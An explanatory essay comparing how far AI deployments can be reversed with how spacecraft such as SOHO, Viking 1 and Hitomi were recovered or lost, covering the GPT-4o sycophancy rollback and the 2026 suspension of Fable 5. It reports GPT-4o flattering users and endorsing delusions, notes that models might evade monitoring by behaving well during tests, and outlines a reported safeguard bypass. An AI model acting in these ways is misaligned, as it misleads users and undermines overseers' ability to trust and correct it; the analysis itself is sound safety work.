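# How far the deployment of an AI model can be reversed, compared with recovering a spacecraft after launch

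## What it means to reverse a deployment

A developer deploys a trained AI model when it puts the model to real use, inside or outside its own company. Reversing a deployment means correcting or ending that use after something has gone wrong. Spaceflight engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades, since nobody can physically reach a probe after launch.

In November 2026 Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977, stopped sending usable data. Engineers still received its carrier signal, the radio wave on which the data normally travels, so they knew its antenna pointed at Earth and its transmitter worked. They suspected a fault in the computer that collects and formats the measurements. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, a radio signal took about 24 hours to reach the probe and its reply took another 24, and NASA expected the diagnosis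 to take weeks or longer.

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, requiring the company to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, with an added filter against a method of bypassing its safeguards that Amazon researchers had reportedly found (Financial Express, *Fable 5 is back*).

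According to Adler's review of the same title, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses space probes to argue that control over an AI far more capable than people must work the first time. Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), arguing that a radio link for repairs does not make a probe accessible, because a fault can occur in the link itself.

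The kind of model behind a chatbot is a file of numbers called weights. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, describes such systems as "gigantic files of literally trillions of numbers". Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and a fairly ordinary program then combines them with the user's text to compute a reply. The file does not wear out. Anyone who copies it has the whole model and, with suitable computers, can run it or change it through further training.

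Who holds a model's weights matters more for reversibility than almost anything else about the model. Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs only on computers its provider controls. Users send requests and get answers back without receiving the weights. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a plan for responding to dangerous behaviour in advanced models after release. The plan covers only models whose developer still controls access, and they judged its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released ones.

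### Stopping, restoring, undoing

People who call a deployment reversible may mean that someone can stop the system, restore it to an earlier, sound state, or undo the effects it has already had on the world.

Suppose a man washes a woollen jumper at 90 degrees, notices halfway through, stops the machine and turns the dial back to 30. He has completely succeeded in stopping the machine and restoring its earlier settings, but neither step reverses the shrinking of the jumper.

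Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 followed the same pattern. The company suspended the model and later brought it back in a modified form, but users kept whatever they had produced with it in the few days before the suspension. Nothing suggests that this material was especially dangerous, and Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same software weaknesses. More generally, the corrections that O'Brien and colleagues list all act on the model or on access to it. They range from restricting users, how often they may call the model, its abilities and its uses to shutting it down. Harm already done comes up only in the follow-up stage, where the developer notifies its customers and offers them a remedy.

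The three meanings carry different weights for a spacecraft. Stopping is worth very little, because engineers are trying to avoid a probe going silent for good. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) defines recovery as restoring the functions needed to reach "existing or redefined" goals, so a craft that continues with a smaller programme also counts as recovered. A harmful AI model usually keeps answering with no fault that users would notice, and the quickest remedy is to switch it off.

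A hosted model is more like a power station than a space probe in that its operators can shut it down. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues note in *Fault Management Metrics*, an engineering paper on how to measure the value of fault handling, that nuclear plant operators who cannot find the cause of a fault can still shut the plant down, losing service rather than risking an explosion. Anthropic had that option, which Voyager's engineers lack, and it is the main reason a hosted model looks so much easier to correct.

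### The steps of a correction

Any correction, on a probe or a server, takes five steps. Somebody has to detect the fault, decide on a response, reach the faulty system, change it, and repair the damage done in the meantime.

Detecting a problem depends on how much data comes back and on whether anyone knows what to look for. The two Voyagers send data at only 160 bits per second, so the mission team gets limited information about their health, as Voyager's project manager explained in WTOP News' *La Voyager 1 alcanzará un día luz de distancia de la Tierra* (2025). Spacecraft engineers can at least list in advance most of what might break. Johnson and colleagues report over 16,000 identified failure modes for NASA's Space Launch System rocket, which analysts group by their effects into more than 100 cases. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. O'Brien and colleagues argue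 that the range of possible uses is too broad for testing before release to find every catastrophic risk. In one of their hypothetical incidents, the developer learns of the misuse from investigative journalists.

Alarms can be wrong, which makes the decision harder. Engineers who set an alarm to go off at small deviations catch more real faults, but they also respond more often to faults that do not exist, and they can lose a mission that way. Johnson and colleagues therefore count false alarms as a new kind of failure that the safety system introduces. AI providers face the same tradeoff. Anthropic said that the new filter on Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but may also flag legitimate coding requests more often than before.

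A responder needs a repair channel, the path by which a correction reaches the fault. This is a radio link for a probe and control of the servers for a hosted model. Johnson and colleagues describe a sequence of detection, diagnosis, decision and response, and O'Brien and colleagues describe one of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Both assume that the responder can reach the system. That assumption is false for an open-weight model on a stranger's computer, so the steps that depend on it fail too.

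A provider can change the system through a rollback, which puts an earlier version back in service; a patch, which alters the current version with new code, new training or an added filter; or a withdrawal, which ends access for some or all users. Repairing the damage is a different task because it depends on what was harmed and hardly at all on the state of the model.

Johnson and colleagues treat the steps as a chain, in which the chance that a correction works is the chance of the first step succeeding multiplied by the chance of each later step succeeding, given that the earlier ones did. If, hypothetically, detection, decision, access and change each had a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps had, the whole correction would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

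### The timing condition

Even a chain without a broken link can be too slow. Johnson and colleagues describe failure response as a race between the effects of the failure, which take time to spread, and the response to it. A correction prevents a loss only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the loss becomes permanent.

The left side is the correction time. It starts when the fault does, which may be long before anybody notices. Action time includes both reaching the system and changing it. The right side is what NASA calls "time to criticality", the time a failure takes to spread until it irrevocably compromises a goal of the system. Our launderer had perhaps a few minutes, while the water was still cold. Neither side includes the time spent repairing damage that the correction didn't prevent.

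The correction time for Voyager 1 cannot fall below 48 hours, even if the engineers decide at once, because news of a fault takes 24 hours to reach Earth and a command takes another 24 to get back. No one on Earth can therefore prevent a loss that becomes permanent within two days. To make the time to criticality much longer, the designers gave the Voyagers a safe mode. If something goes wrong, the craft can put themselves into this mode, keeping power and radio contact while they wait for instructions and people work out what happened.

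A provider can likewise gain time without responding any faster. O'Brien and colleagues suggest limiting how often users can call a model, partly because slower output does less harm before someone steps in.

The condition has two complications. First, engineers can only estimate the time to criticality in advance, and Johnson and colleagues point out that overestimating how long a part will last has much the same effect as failing to detect the fault. Second, a system with many users can cause many separate harms, whereas a probe usually faces one decisive loss. If a faulty model gives bad advice to a million people, each case has its own time to criticality, and some of those times will pass before the provider acts. Correction then prevents part of the harm, and the useful question is how much.

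Some faults also develop too quickly for any realistic response. In *HR-37*, a rule for spacecraft that carry crews, NASA acknowledges that its systems cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that recovery may be impossible even when they do. When recovery is impossible, isolating the fault has to be enough. For a hosted model, the closest equivalent to isolation is cutting off access.

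A reader who commented on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* restated Yudkowsky's argument as being about a system that goes off course faster than its controller can correct it. That seems a better way to frame the dispute than asking whether AI is like a space probe, because people can at least try to estimate how fast a system goes off course and how fast it can be corrected.

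### What differs between a probe and a model

The same inequality applies to both systems, but its quantities differ, mostly because of four features: the number of copies, the speed of access, whether anyone works against the repair, and who bears the harm.

Voyager 1 is a single spacecraft, but a model runs in as many copies as its provider needs to serve customers, all with the same flaws. While the provider holds every copy, this is mostly an advantage, because a single change reaches every user and the previous version is still stored unchanged, a backup no probe has. When Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, for example, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The advantage shrinks as more parties run the model. Anthropic still had to re-enable Fable 5 on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft after restoring access on its own services. Once copies are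 on machines the provider can't reach, having more of them only makes the repair harder.

The probe's biggest disadvantage is access. At 160 bits per second, a single megabyte takes almost 14 hours to arrive, on top of the day the signal spends in transit. A provider's engineers can reach their own servers more or less immediately, so their delays come from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release and Meta withdrew its chatbot Galactica after three days.

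Some users of AI models study a developer's latest fix and look for a way around it, so a filter on a model may become less effective over time. Engineers repairing Voyager 1 have to deal with radiation, cold and a dwindling power supply, but nobody is trying to undo their work. O'Brien and colleagues warn that skilled attackers may evade a developer's monitoring, and that advanced models might do so too, perhaps by behaving well during tests. Resistance can also be lawful, as customers who have built products on a model have good reason to object when it is withdrawn.

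When an uncrewed probe fails, the loss falls on the agency, its scientists and the public that funded them. Adler notes that they can try again with a few years' work and some hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a failure with superhuman AI would allow no second attempt. A deployed model can harm people who never used it or agreed to the risk, while the developer loses revenue, reputation and customers if it withdraws the model. Because the developer also decides when to start a correction, it has reasons to start late. O'Brien and colleagues think that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to offset those reasons.

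## How spacecraft are repaired from Earth, and how the repair link fails

Engineers have to build a probe's repair systems into it before launch. Most of these systems give engineers more time to fix a fault or keep the radio working. They depend on one another, and a routine command can disable one months before anyone needs it.

### What makes a craft repairable

Spacecraft must detect faults on board, because controllers are in contact with most of them for only part of the day. Software or simple circuits compare sensor readings with limits and respond when a reading is outside them. SOHO, a solar observatory launched in December 1995 and run jointly by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), carried three gyroscopes to measure its roll, which is its rotation around the axis that points at the Sun. One of them, gyro B, was used to detect when the craft was rolling too fast.

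A spacecraft usually responds to a serious alarm by entering safe mode. If it is solar-powered, it stops its scientific work, turns its panels to the Sun and often sends data at a lower rate. SOHO's safe mode used hard-wired circuits, not the main computer, to keep the craft facing the Sun with thrusters, sun sensors and one gyro. Its designers meant this mode to work for at least 48 hours.

Duplicate parts can keep a spacecraft working when something breaks. When SOHO entered safe mode, it also switched to a second set of control equipment in case the first had caused the trouble. Duplicates help much less when controllers send a wrong number from Earth, because they normally load the same settings into both sets.

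Engineers can rewrite a craft's memory by radio, which lets them change those settings and much of the software. Few rescues would be possible otherwise, but a command sent with the wrong address can overwrite something vital. Many craft therefore keep a copy of their basic software in memory that ordinary commands cannot alter, and the computer can restart from that copy.

A long silence may mean that Earth has stopped sending or that the craft's receiver has failed, and nothing on board can distinguish the two. Some craft carry a timer that responds to such a silence. Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in July 1976, received a timer program by radio in January 1982. One of its two receivers had already failed, and the other lost its lock on the signal when its case rose above 25°C. The program would start a transmission by itself if eight scheduled ones passed without a command arriving,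 which would take 56 to 64 days (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*).

Finally, engineers test an unusual command on a replica of the spacecraft, either spare hardware or a computer simulation, before they send it. The replica has to match the spacecraft. NASA's simulator for SOHO lacked some software changes that engineers had already made on the spacecraft, according to the final report of the joint board that investigated SOHO's loss (NASA/ESA, 1998).

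### SOHO: lost in five hours, recovered in three months

SOHO circles a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun. A radio signal covers that distance in five seconds, so signal delay played no part in what happened.

In February 1997 the contractor's team that operated SOHO changed a stored command sequence so that it could stop gyro A when the gyro wasn't needed, to reduce wear. But safe mode uses gyro A to control roll. An on-board function normally restarts the gyro when safe mode begins, and the new sequence left that function disabled. The board attributed this to the sequence's author not knowing the system well enough. Nobody outside the team heard about the change, and nobody used the new option for 16 months.

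The team used it on 24 June 1998, during a compressed schedule that ran several maintenance jobs without a break. NASA's simulator had indicated problems with the plan and ESA's had produced different results, and engineers were still working out why the results differed while the plan was under way. A mistake in another stored sequence then left gyro B on a setting that multiplied its readings by 20. At 23:16 Universal Time the false reading set off the roll alarm, and SOHO went into safe mode. The team corrected the setting on gyro B but did not notice that gyro A had stopped.

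When controllers began to return SOHO to normal operation, the computer took the reading from gyro A, which was not spinning, and subtracted the small error expected from a running gyro. This produced a false roll reading. After 15 minutes the thrusters fired to correct the false roll and set the spacecraft rolling. Gyro B measured this roll correctly, and at 02:35 it triggered safe mode again.

Gyro A now showed no roll, while gyro B showed some. The engineers concluded that B was faulty, switched it off, and started the recovery again. Switching off B also removed the roll alarm. The spin grew until SOHO tilted too far from the Sun, and a different alarm triggered safe mode for a third time, at 04:38. By then the craft was turning too fast for safe mode to control, and its data stopped five minutes later.

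The NASA/ESA board found nothing wrong with the spacecraft. It concluded that checking whether gyro A was spinning, at any time in those five hours, would have prevented the loss. SOHO had stored the evidence in the last three frames of data from before each alarm, and the team's script required them to read these frames before going further. A 1994 defect report that the control centre couldn't display the frames conveniently was still unresolved.

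Despite the timing condition, hurrying usually doesn't help when a craft is in safe mode. The team began to leave safe mode about two hours after the first alarm and 46 minutes after the second, although the designers had allowed for 48 hours. A similar shortcut in March had caused a second alarm but no lasting harm, and the board thought this had given the operators false confidence.

With no data coming in, engineers began the recovery by running a model of SOHO's motion forward from its last minutes of data. The model predicted that the craft would settle into a spin about an axis pointing roughly at the Sun, which would leave the solar panels with little or no light. Vandenbussche explains in *SOHO's Recovery* that this would change as SOHO travelled round the Sun with the Earth at about one degree a day, because the axis of a spinning object keeps its direction in space. After roughly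 90 days the axis would be at right angles to the direction of the Sun, and the panels would face the Sun for half of each turn. ESA said in *Efforts to recover SOHO spacecraft continue as inquiry board co-chairs named* (1998) that enough light to charge the batteries might return within a few weeks, if its reading of the last data was right.

The orbit also set a deadline. SOHO's path is unstable without an occasional push from its thrusters, and from mid-November the craft would have drifted away ever faster into its own orbit round the Sun. The team had to finish before the end of November. The sunlight would be best in late September, and the team could not make it come sooner. Vandenbussche calls it fortunate that this fell before the deadline.

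Meanwhile controllers sent commands for at least 12 hours a day, in case one got through. On 23 July the 305-metre Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico sent a radar signal to SOHO, and a NASA antenna in California picked up the echo. This confirmed the craft's position and showed that it was turning about once a minute. On 3 August, after almost six weeks of silence, ground stations detected its carrier signal in bursts of two to ten seconds.

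The batteries were so flat that their chargers would not stay on. For ten hours engineers kept resending the command to switch a charger on, and on 8 August they received seven frames of data before they disconnected the battery again to save it. Sending data took at least 105 watts, but the batteries could only gain charge if the whole craft drew less than 67, so for weeks the team had to alternate between charging and other work.

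At least 48 of the 200 kilograms of fuel in the tank had frozen, and so had several thrusters and their pipes. Thawing the tank took 275 hours of heating, with three breaks to recharge the batteries. The engineers also patched the on-board software so that the heaters ran only while the panels were supplying power. On 16 September, 83 days after the loss, they slowed the spin in steps and then deliberately triggered safe mode to turn SOHO back to the Sun. It returned to normal operation on 25 September.

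All twelve of SOHO's instruments still worked, some better than before, although temperatures on board had ranged from about +100°C to below −120°C. Two of the three gyros had failed, and the third failed in December 1998. Engineers wrote a patch, tested it in Europe and had the spacecraft flying without gyros by 1 February 1999.

The recovery took three months, against a deadline of about five, and more than 160 people worked on it. Their skill decided the outcome from 3 August onwards. Before then, the outcome depended almost entirely on the orbit, because a craft without power cannot receive commands.

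Engineers have also rescued spacecraft or worked around their faults by radio, including Voyager, Galileo, Huygens, Spirit and Kepler, while astronauts repaired the Hubble telescope in orbit.

### Repairs that destroyed the craft

By 1982, three of the Viking 1 lander's four batteries were losing capacity, and specialists recommended a different way of charging them. Mudgway dates the command for this change to 19 November 1982. The lander did not send its expected reply, and the project declared an emergency the next day.

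The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch. They soon realised that they had written the new charging instructions into the part of memory that held the antenna's pointing directions. The antenna was presumably still moving on schedule, but towards the wrong parts of the sky. One receiver had already failed and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so commands as well as replies depended on where it pointed.

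The engineers used an old simulation program to work out where the corrupted numbers would point the antenna, and found that it would line up with Earth only by chance on particular days. An antenna also picks up some signal from directions it isn't facing, so they tried transmitting while it pointed away from Earth. They calculated that an 80-kilowatt transmission should arrive at 10 to 25 times the strength needed. Controllers had been entering commands by hand at two minutes each, far too slowly for a plan that called for 30 commands every 20 minutes, so they adapted other software to send them automatically. They also tried to restart the computer, changed transmitter parts and drove the antenna to its limits to reset its position.

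None of the attempts to contact Viking Lander 1 produced a reply, and the project gave up in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) gave 5 May as the first date on which the lander's timer could start a transmission. The timer was unlikely to restore contact, because it protected against a dead receiver and its signal would have left through the same misdirected antenna. Nobody heard from the lander again.

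**Mars Global Surveyor.** This NASA orbiter had worked at Mars for years when engineers updated a setting on its two redundant control systems in September 2005. They entered the number with slightly different precision on each system. The difference had no practical effect, but they decided to correct it anyway, and in June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), this removed the limits on how far a solar panel could turn and corrupted the direction the main antenna would point during an emergency.

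Neither error had a noticeable effect for five months. On 2 November 2006 a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated the panel's joint as stuck and put the craft into its emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated. The power software classified the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging short, and the other battery could not power the craft alone.

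The controllers saw alarms at their first contact that day, but the data showed no immediate danger. Two hours later their main receivers detected nothing, because the second error had pointed the antenna away from Earth. Both batteries probably ran flat within 12 hours. The team declared an emergency on 4 November, when the craft was almost certainly beyond help, and ended its recovery attempts on 28 January 2007. NASA's board found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the mistake.

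The Soviet Union lost the probe Phobos 1 on its way to Mars in 1988. *Phobos 1 Lost* attributes the loss to a typing error in one line of code, though it is a short entry on Earl Green's history site and so weaker evidence than an agency's investigation. The error turned a routine command into one that shut down attitude control, the system that keeps a craft pointing the right way. Controllers learned of the problem when the probe missed a scheduled contact on 2 September, a few days after the command. By then it was tumbling and could not keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and they never regained contact.

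Japan's space agency JAXA launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it 38 days later. Its gyros measured rotation quickly but drifted, so software corrected them with a star tracker, a camera that works out direction from the stars. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the failure, partly by simulation. Early on 26 March the star tracker briefly dropped out while the software's estimate of the gyro error happened to be high, and the estimate stayed high. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour when it was still. It used the satellite's spinning wheels to counter this rotation, which set the satellite turning.

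The star tracker soon recovered and gave the correct direction. But engineers had set the software to reject its readings whenever they differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree, partly to filter out noise. The sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the software didn't use it for this purpose.

The satellite was spinning at 21.7 degrees an hour, or one full turn in about 17 hours, which was too slow to break anything. But its wheels were approaching their limit, and just after 10:06 Japanese time it switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thrusters fired with the wrong settings and sped up the spin. About half an hour later the satellite broke up. Its solar panels probably snapped off at the base.

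Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that controllers had loaded the thruster settings on 28 February to allow for a boom that had just extended and changed the satellite's balance. Hitomi passed over ground stations three times between the start of the false rotation and the break-up, and its data showed the problem each time. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan's Hitomi Observatory* reports that no one responded because there were no instructions for that particular warning. JAXA ended its recovery efforts on 28 April, after learning that both panels had come off.

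On SOHO, Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, a mistake in the emergency settings turned a manageable fault into a loss. The mistakes had been there for 16 months, five months and four weeks respectively, without causing trouble because ordinary operation doesn't use those settings. Many of the commands that led to these losses were maintenance, sent to spare a gyro, save some batteries or make two numbers agree.

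### Landings, orbit insertions and Mars Observer

All these craft had hours in which someone might have helped, but a craft landing on Mars takes only about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the planets are. Even when Mars is closest, a reply to a distress signal would take six minutes to arrive, plus the time someone needs to read the signal. In most cases the lander has already landed or crashed when the first sign of trouble reaches Earth.

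Entering orbit takes longer than landing, but the engine has to fire as the craft passes the planet, often behind it and out of radio contact. If the engine doesn't fire, the craft flies past. Safe mode doesn't help in either case because it works by stopping and waiting, and neither maneuver can be delayed. Designers have to program the whole sequence in advance, including responses to the faults they can foresee.

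NASA lost Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to go into orbit. Engineers had programmed the craft to turn off its transmitter before pressurising its fuel tanks, since the shock of opening the valves might damage the radio. They never heard from it again. The investigating board had no data from the event and could only name a most probable cause. It thought a little oxidiser had leaked past some valves during the 11-month flight, met fuel in the pipes during pressurisation and burst a line, which would have sent the craft into a spin.

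If the board was right, a perfect radio link would have made no difference. Software can switch to a spare when a part breaks, but no command can mend a burst pipe. Yudkowsky draws on both this loss and Viking 1's, but they are different kinds of failure. On Viking 1, a fairly small correction would probably have been enough if the lander had been able to receive it.

### Four conditions for recovery

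Recovering a spacecraft first requires contact, but one-way contact is enough to begin. SOHO carried out a sequence of commands on 3 August, five days before it returned any readable data. Without replies, however, engineers have to guess what effect their commands are having. During the four months they spent trying to recover Viking 1, they could not tell whether a command had failed to arrive or had arrived and made no difference.

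The craft also needs power, at least some of the time, because the receiver, computer and heaters stop without it. SOHO lost power and regained it as it moved along its orbit. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency orientation drained its batteries, and the craft sent no data that would have shown controllers they needed to change that orientation.

Engineers need enough time to repair a spacecraft before it is lost. A working safe mode can extend that time from hours to weeks. Hitomi's safe mode shortened it to about half an hour, during which the satellite was out of contact.

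Finally, the fault has to leave the repair channel open, or something unconnected with the fault has to reopen it. SOHO's fault closed the channel for almost six weeks, until the slow change in the angle of the sunlight reopened it. Viking 1 once had a second receiver that might have done the same. By November 1982, its remaining receiver, its transmitters and its timer all relied on one antenna and one set of pointing numbers, so a single bad command cut every route. To find this weakness, an engineer would have had to trace what each backup depended on, not just count the backups. A provider that relies on controlling its own servers to correct a model has to do the same.

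## Rolling back, withdrawing and patching a hosted model

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the text goes to computers that OpenAI controls, where routing software passes it to a machine with a particular set of weights in memory. The user sees only a product name, and OpenAI can change the weights used under that name between one question and the next. To swap versions, engineers load the other weights on some machines, send those machines a share of the requests, check that nothing breaks, and move the rest across.

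A rollback redirects requests to an older version of the model. It works only if the provider has kept that version, controls where requests go, and has some sign that the current version is at fault.

Keeping the older version is the easy part, but the engineers also have to keep the instructions and filters that went with it. Restoring the old weights doesn't by itself remove anything the system stored elsewhere while the faulty version was running, such as the details ChatGPT can save about a user from earlier conversations.

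Controlling the requests is nearly as easy while everyone reaches the model through its provider. But it has the same weakness that ended the Viking 1 mission, where every backup relied on one antenna. All of a provider's remedies, from a small patch to a complete shutdown, run through the same servers and staff accounts, so anything that locked the engineers out would disable every remedy. OpenAI kept control of its servers when it corrected GPT-4o in 2025, as did Anthropic with Fable 5 in 2026, so neither case tested that weakness.

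Detecting that something is wrong is harder. OpenAI had plenty of data about GPT-4o in April 2025 but still released an update that it had to roll back within days.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported users' complaints that it endorsed delusions and destructive ideas.

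Late in training, the model writes replies to sample prompts, scores called reward signals grade them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

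Before launch, the results of OpenAI's usual automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about the change in tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' unease and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

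The user trial was unlikely to settle the question. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and users provided both the ratings that helped to push the model towards flattery in training and the approval that cleared it for release. The trial therefore added little as a second check, because it was prone to the same error.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early use, internal measurements and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they were sure the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly, and on Monday they started the full rollback. It took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. The correction was complete about five days after the first users got the update, and noticing and confirming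 the fault took about three of those days. This account comes from OpenAI, which published no test scores or count of complaints.

This rollback was a favourable case because the previous version had been in service until a few days earlier, so hardly anyone depended on the new one yet, and the fault appeared in ordinary conversations where many people could see it. Even so, ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time, and the rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

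OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. It also conceded that its tests won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems, so it expects to correct some faults of this kind only after deployment.

### From narrow limits to full shutdown

A rollback doesn't help when the earlier version has the same fault, or when the provider can't tell whether it does. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too. In 2023 they found very little public work on what a developer should do after release, and their toolkit seems to be the first full account of the options.

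The mildest options affect particular users. A provider can block people it suspects of misuse or, in an emergency, cut off everyone who is not on a pre-approved list of customers. It can cap how many prompts users send in an hour, how many calls the model makes to outside software, or how many products other companies build on it. It can also remove features and make the model less capable, for example by reducing how much text it can consider at once or by resetting each session after a certain number of replies. Filters can block output that looks like malicious code or the genome of a virus. More severe restrictions include forbidding high-stakes applications and stopping the model from browsing the web or operating other programs.

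A provider can also shut a model down to different degrees. It can withdraw one version from the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, or delete the model altogether, and it can commit not to redeploy the model until outsiders have reviewed it. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine these measures and to have some trigger automatically, for failures too fast for people to handle. They warn that a shutdown can break the products that customers have built on the model, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. A provider can always turn the model off, but doing so may be unsafe for a hospital that relies on it.

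A provider can switch a model off without knowing anything about its users, but it needs more information to restrict the model selectively. To block a group of users, it has to know who its users are, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify than paying customers. To forbid a use, it has to know what customers are doing. In one of their hypothetical incidents, a company under attack considers keeping its approved customers connected, but withdraws the model from everyone because the attackers might break into the approved accounts.

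### How a limit on some users became a withdrawal for all

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior US officials that his researchers had got the new model to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. The order to pull the model arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

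Formally, the government had only banned foreign nationals from using the model, not ordered a worldwide withdrawal. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A provider can block a country fairly well by checking where requests come from, but this doesn't show whether an engineer in Chicago is French or an engineer in Paris is American.

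The order focused on nationality because of the law the government used. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

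It is doubtful that the rules cover a hosted model. The same essay argues that a user who receives a reply never sees the weights, and that the regulator has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the hosted model's replies to a huge number of questions. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputes that access amounts to a release of the technology.

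Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Officials had then described the bypass only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic considers narrower bypasses unavoidable for every provider, and argued that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

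By 30 June Anthropic could give a fuller account, adding to its first statement that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could also write the demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

The government's account is different. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes the administration's complaints and a source close to the company, who said it never refused and never received any details. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass,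 but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. According to S&P Global, a Commerce Department official, Kessler, later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is more concrete than anything in the government's public statements, though it comes from the party with the most to lose. It is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence of how far a determined person could have pushed the same technique, which officials could not have known with only a day to decide. Anthropic reports that the government's testing centre has since examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. On the published evidence, the order looks like an overreaction to this particular bypass.

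The industry had no agreed way to judge such a finding, and Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale would score how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The last two affect how soon a bypass leads to harm, so scoring them would give a rough estimate of the time to criticality.

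Anthropic stopped Fable 5 within hours and took 19 days to restore it. The model had been available for only three days before the shutdown, but a member of the UK parliament whom Nolan cites said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. Mythos 5 came back sooner for some users, because its customers were a short list of known organisations and the government could approve a set of American ones on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. As part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity to the government, according to a letter described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

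### Three ways to patch a model

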